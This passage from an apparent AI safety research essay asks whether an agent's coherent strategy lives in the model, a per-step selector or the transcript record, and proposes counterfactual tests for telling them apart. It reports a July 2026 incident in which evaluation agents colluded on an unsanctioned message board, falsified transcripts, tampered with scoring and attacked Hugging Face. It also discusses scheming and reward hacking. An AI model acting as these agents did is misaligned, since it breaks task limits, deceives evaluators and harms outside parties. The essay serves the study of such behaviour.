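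Shepherd's developers already change an agent's instructions and replay its run from the first point where the change affects its behaviour. The same method could test the effect of a note. An experimenter would copy a run just after the agent wrote a note about a shortcut, then keep the note in half of the copies and replace it with an irrelevant one in the rest. Within each group, half of the copies would use a selector and half would pick candidates at random. To isolate the note's effect, the experimenter would also need to remove the original shortcut from the transcript in every copy. If the shortcut returned often only in copies with both the original note and the selector, selection and the stored text would be working together, as they do in the ten-step model. Blocking the shortcut partway through would then show whether the agent looked for another way to get the same result.

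## Whether the strategy belongs to the model, the selector or the record

Suppose a run contains a coherent strategy, with early steps that help only later and a way around obstacles. An engineer who wants to remove it could retrain the model, replace the selector or clear the record. Which of these works depends on which of the three the strategy belongs to.

### Three accounts and a combination

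On the model account, the model already had the disposition and selection only exposed it. Every step of the strategy came from the generator, since the selector only chose among its proposals. The steps also fit together, and a model learns how such sequences go mostly in training. Even without a selector, Gui's coding agents looked in one place after another for a published fix. But this account can stretch the word "disposition" too far. In the ten-step model, the generator alone completes the plan about once in ten trillion runs, which is too rare to call a tendency.

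On the selector account, the foresight came from the selector. If a chess novice suggests eight moves in every position, a grandmaster picks one each time, and they win, the plan was the grandmaster's, although the novice suggested every move. This comparison fits a selector that estimates how the rest of the run will go, like the one Zainullina and colleagues trained, but it poorly fits a short-sighted selector, which has no foresight to contribute.

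On the record account, the strategy belongs to the record because neither the weights nor the selector's standard changes during a run. If step 7 depends on what happened at step 2, that information must have come through the record. Any competent model given the same record should then continue the plan, as some models did when they took over GPT-4o-mini's trades. But GPT-5.1 returned to the assigned goal from the same transcript, so the record does not fully determine what a model does next.

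A fourth view treats the parts as one policy. In the notation of the selection loop, it takes action $a$, given the record $s$, with probability

$$\pi_N(a\mid s)=\Pr\big[S(a_1,\dots,a_N\mid s)=a\big],\qquad a_i\sim G(\cdot\mid s).$$

The combined policy has dispositions that the generator lacks. In the ten-step model, the generator proposes the first deviation on 5% of draws, but the combined policy makes it 34% of the time. The policy takes the record as input and also writes to it, so over a whole run the generator, selector and record act together. Anyone who uses the agent deals only with the combination, and a forecast of the agent's behaviour has to describe that combination. However, attributing a strategy to the whole system doesn't tell an engineer what to repair.

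### Four tests

Each account predicts something different when an experimenter changes one part and leaves the rest alone.

| Test | Strategy in the model | Strategy in the selector | Strategy in the record | Strategy in the combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the selector, from the first step, with a random choice among the same candidates | It still appears, perhaps less often | It disappears | It rarely starts, but continues once its early steps are in the record | It becomes much rarer |
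| Switch selection off midway | It continues | It stops | It continues | It continues only if the record already makes the next steps likely |
| Delete or reword the record midway | The model starts towards the same end again | The selector steers the run back | It stops | It may restart, depending on the model and the selector |
| Hand the record to a different model and keep the selector | It stops, unless the new model has the same disposition | It continues if the new model proposes suitable steps | It continues | Either is possible, because the new model makes a new combination |

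The ten-step plan succeeds 20% of the time with selection among eight candidates and a carrier that raises the proposal rate from 5% to 30%. Replacing selection with random choice from the start lowers that to about one in a million.

For the other tests, the experimenter copies a run just after the fifth deviation and continues each copy under different conditions.

| Change after the fifth deviation | Chance of completing the last five |
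|---|---|
| None | 74% |
| Selection switched off | 0.24% |
| Carrier deleted once, and the next deviation leaves a new one | 27% |
| Carrier deleted after every step | 0.43% |
| New model that responds to the record in the same way | 74% |
| New model that ignores the record and proposes each step on 1% of draws | 0.0003% |

The selector and the record both deserve some credit, although the second test alone would point to the selector and repeatedly deleting the carrier would point to the record. Selection makes the last five steps about 300 times as likely when the carrier is present, and about 14,000 times as likely when it is absent. The size of one part's contribution therefore depends on the other part, as the combined view predicts, so there is no single correct way to divide the credit.

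The answer is clearer at other rates. If the generator proposed each step on 90% of draws regardless of the record, the plan would still have a 59% chance of being completed with selection switched off, and the model account would be right. If it proposed each step on 30% of draws regardless of the record, deleting the record would change nothing, but switching selection off would leave the plan almost no chance, which fits the selector account. If a carrier raised the rate to 95% in any competent model, the plan would usually continue without a selector but would rarely survive the loss of the carrier. Where a strategy is located therefore depends on the particular agent, and may differ between two agents that behave alike.

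Saving the rejected candidates at every step would be an easy start, because without them it is unclear how much the selector contributed to runs such as the one that fetched a published answer.

The deletion test needs care because deleting the transcript leaves the files in place. Pakhomov and colleagues also found that a falsely tidy history can make an agent perform worse, so a change in behaviour after rewording might come from the false history rather than the loss of the plan.

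### The July 2026 incident

A coordinated strategy can also develop with no selector reported. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a program through one specified weakness and retrieve a hidden string as proof. The agents were supposed to work in isolation. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), conducted for the AI evaluation organisation METR, found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Roughly 95% of the agents involved in the attack ran on an internal research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

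This investigation and the technical report that OpenAI published in August both describe how the agents worked and why they joined, and neither mentions a selector choosing among candidate actions at each step. OpenAI's products can use a second model to review risky actions before they run, but these evaluations ran without it. The agents did have a lasting record, made up of the board and each agent's own transcript. OpenAI withheld some details of how it trained and used the research model, so the reports can't rule out a selector, but dispositions and a shared record are enough to explain the conduct they describe.

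Most of the agents on the board had tasks that could not be solved as intended. They worked out how to produce the hidden string without using the specified weakness, but expected the scorer to read their transcripts and reject it. An AI classifier examined the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. It found that 97 sought access to the scorer or information about it, 89 sought solutions or records of other attempts, and 21 cited helping other agents. The categories overlap, and Wijk and colleagues had no time to check the classifications closely. Many agents wrote that the attack was outside their task. One concluded that it should continue because the task was impossible and there were "peers doing it".

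This conduct meets both tests of a coherent strategy when the agents are considered as a group. Some agents ended or endangered their own runs to learn how the scorer worked, which was useful only if other agents later acted on the information. The group also tried several ways to get a passing score, including replacing the program under attack, falsifying transcripts and tampering with the scoring. That work led to the search for clues at Hugging Face.

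A rough version of the deletion test took place on July 6, before the runs that led to the attack, when OpenAI replaced the service that held an earlier message board and erased its messages. Agents started new runs on July 7, and by the next day they had built new boards by different methods. The agent that founded the main one did not know about another that had appeared about five hours earlier. Agents still tended to build boards after the old messages were gone, which favours the view that the strategy belongs to the model.

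But an earlier record may have helped create that tendency. OpenAI says the research model trained while agents already had an unintended message board, and that its training reinforced the use of improvised channels. Text in a shared service could thus have become a disposition in the weights. A test at the time of the attack would find the disposition in the model but would not show where it came from.

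The founder of the main board also passed its notes to a newer agent with the same task and a larger budget, and the newer agent then assigned work to hundreds of others. Of 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues sampled, nine had received assignments traceable to it. The separate GPT-5.6 Sol agents joined the attack too, which shows that the record could influence more than one model. But all these agents had the same developer and may have learned similar habits, so this is weak evidence that any competent model would have continued.

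An evaluation that OpenAI built afterwards supports the combined view. In preliminary tests, a model's tendency to attack infrastructure outside its task could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with the harness and standing instructions that OpenAI uses in its products. These change the model's situation without retraining it, so the agents' willingness to attack is better described as a disposition under particular instructions than as a fixed rate for the model.

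### Would such a strategy be scheming?

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith reserves the term "scheming" for models whose goals reach beyond the episode, so a coherent plan that the task-giver would reject is not enough by itself. He defines an episode as the span of time over which training directly pressures a model to care about consequences, and this span can differ from a single agent run.

Suppose training rewards a model for collecting gold coins within ten minutes. A model whose goal is to collect as many coins as possible in those ten minutes may earn the same reward as one whose goal is to collect as many as possible over all time. The second goal extends beyond the episode, even though training produced it, because the reward does not depend on what happens after the ten minutes.

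Carlsmith calls this span the "incentivized episode" and distinguishes it from the "intuitive episode", a natural-looking unit such as one game or one conversation. In his example, an agent can either take 1 point for itself each day or give 10 points to the next day's agent. If the incentivized episode is one day, training does not push the agent to give the points away. Simple policy-gradient training, which strengthens actions that earned reward, produces agents that take the point. But in some settings another method, Q-learning, produced agents that gave the points away almost 90% of the time, although it was meant to ignore later days' rewards. Developers therefore can't assume that rewards outside the episode they defined have no effect on training.

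Even an elaborate plan does not meet Carlsmith's requirement if it ends with a passing score in the same run. The requirement also concerns the model's goals, which per-step selection doesn't change. A far-sighted selector could assemble a long deception from the outputs of a generator that had no long-term goal. People might reasonably fear that agent as much as a scheming one, but calling the model a schemer would wrongly attribute the selector's goal to it.

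The July agents are harder to classify because some of them worked for benefits that would come after their own runs had ended. Those benefits fall outside the intuitive episode but may still fall within the incentivized one, since OpenAI trained the research model to collaborate with other agents. The agents also often sacrificed little, because those that had already seen the hidden string expected the scorer to fail them. One wrote that its own utility was "maybe already near zero".

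Scheming also has to be covert. The agents put great effort into deceiving the automated scorer, but Wijk and colleagues found only rare and weak reasoning about hiding from people, with exceptions such as harmless-sounding descriptions attached to malicious changes. No agent tried to alert a human. On this evidence, very large-scale reward hacking describes the incident better than scheming, though the agents' behaviour leaves their underlying goals uncertain.

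Alex Mallen's behavioural selection model explains why behaviour leaves that uncertain. On this account, training favours patterns of computation that cause their own selection, and very different motivations can do this. A fitness-seeker aims for selection itself or something close to it, such as reward. A schemer seeks selection as a means to long-term power. A model may also have a patchwork of narrower aims, such as writing code that returns the answers a test expects. All three can act identically in training but differently once they have other opportunities.

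Within a run, the corresponding process works through the record. When a pattern's actions leave a carrier there, the pattern gets more chances to operate but doesn't become stronger in the weights. It loses those chances when the carrier disappears, unless developers later train on the run.

Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* argues that fitness-seekers are generally safer than schemers because their goals are narrow and separate instances do not share them. An instance that cares only about its own reward would readily report another to earn more. The July agents mostly helped one another instead, which does not match that description well, although many had little of their own reward left to lose.

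Redwood Research also warns that such motivations may be unstable. One instance could acquire a more ambitious goal, perhaps by chance or from an unusually ambitious task, and pass it to others through persistent memory or shared context. The July board is a partial example, since techniques, assignments and an interest in helping the "collective" spread through it. Most agents still connected the work to passing their tasks, so there is little sign that a new long-term goal took over.

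Mallen has since said that he expects motivations to change during deployment as AI systems gain memory and better ways to communicate, much as culture has shaped human motivation. But he also says that current systems tend to break down in very long contexts, where errors often accumulate instead of getting corrected. He expects cultural change to matter once AI systems are coherent and stable enough to sustain it.

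### Systematic or scattered failures

According to the incoherence view, failures in long runs come mostly from confusion. An agent loses track of its task, acts on a false belief or tries things at random, and an observer who sees only the harmful result imagines a plan behind it. This view conflicts with all the accounts above because, if it is right, there is no strategy to locate.

Repeating a run can help to tell the two apart. If $X$ is the result of a run and $\tau$ the intended result, the average squared error splits into two parts:

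$$\mathbb{E}\big[(X-\tau)^2\big]=\big(\mathbb{E}[X]-\tau\big)^2+\operatorname{Var}(X).$$

The first part measures systematic error and the second measures scatter. An agent that always orders ten items too many has an average squared error of 100, all of it systematic. An agent that orders ten too many or ten too few at random has the same average squared error, but all of it is scatter.

In the 2026 counter experiment, the model carried on from the wrong number in all 20 runs, so the failure was systematic even though it involved no plan. The failures in July 2026 were also concentrated, mostly on tasks that no model had solved. OpenAI's version of ExploitGym had 898 tasks, including 198 that remained unsolved after many attempts. These made up 22% of the tasks but 93% of those discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as any other. This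 may partly be because an agent that solves its task finishes early and has less time to find the board. Participation in the board also rose with the amount of reasoning OpenAI allowed, but longer runs give more chances for any failure, including scattered ones.

The July agents had a fairly consistent aim, but the erratic way they pursued it supports the incoherence view more. They spent days trying to defeat a transcript check that did not exist, and they could have passed by submitting the string they already had. Wijk and colleagues also describe agents that invented patterns in random-looking system resets, destroyed their own runs in experiments, and gave others about 40 seconds to veto a risky proposal. Many had no clear idea of how attacking Hugging Face would help. The investigators used AI agents to read most of the transcripts and warn that these readers may have exaggerated how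 well the group coordinated.

Per-step selection could make random errors systematic. Suppose that at each of 40 steps, a candidate is equally likely to push the result one unit too high or one unit too low. Without a selector, the errors mostly cancel, and the final result is typically about six units off in either direction. Now suppose a selector chooses among eight candidates at each step, slightly overrates those that push upwards, and always picks one when it can. There is nearly always at least one, so the run ends about 40 units too high on average. The consistent direction comes from the selector's small bias, not from the generator. Repeated runs would all fail in the same way, but this would not be a strategy unless the agent also took preparatory steps and found a way around obstacles.
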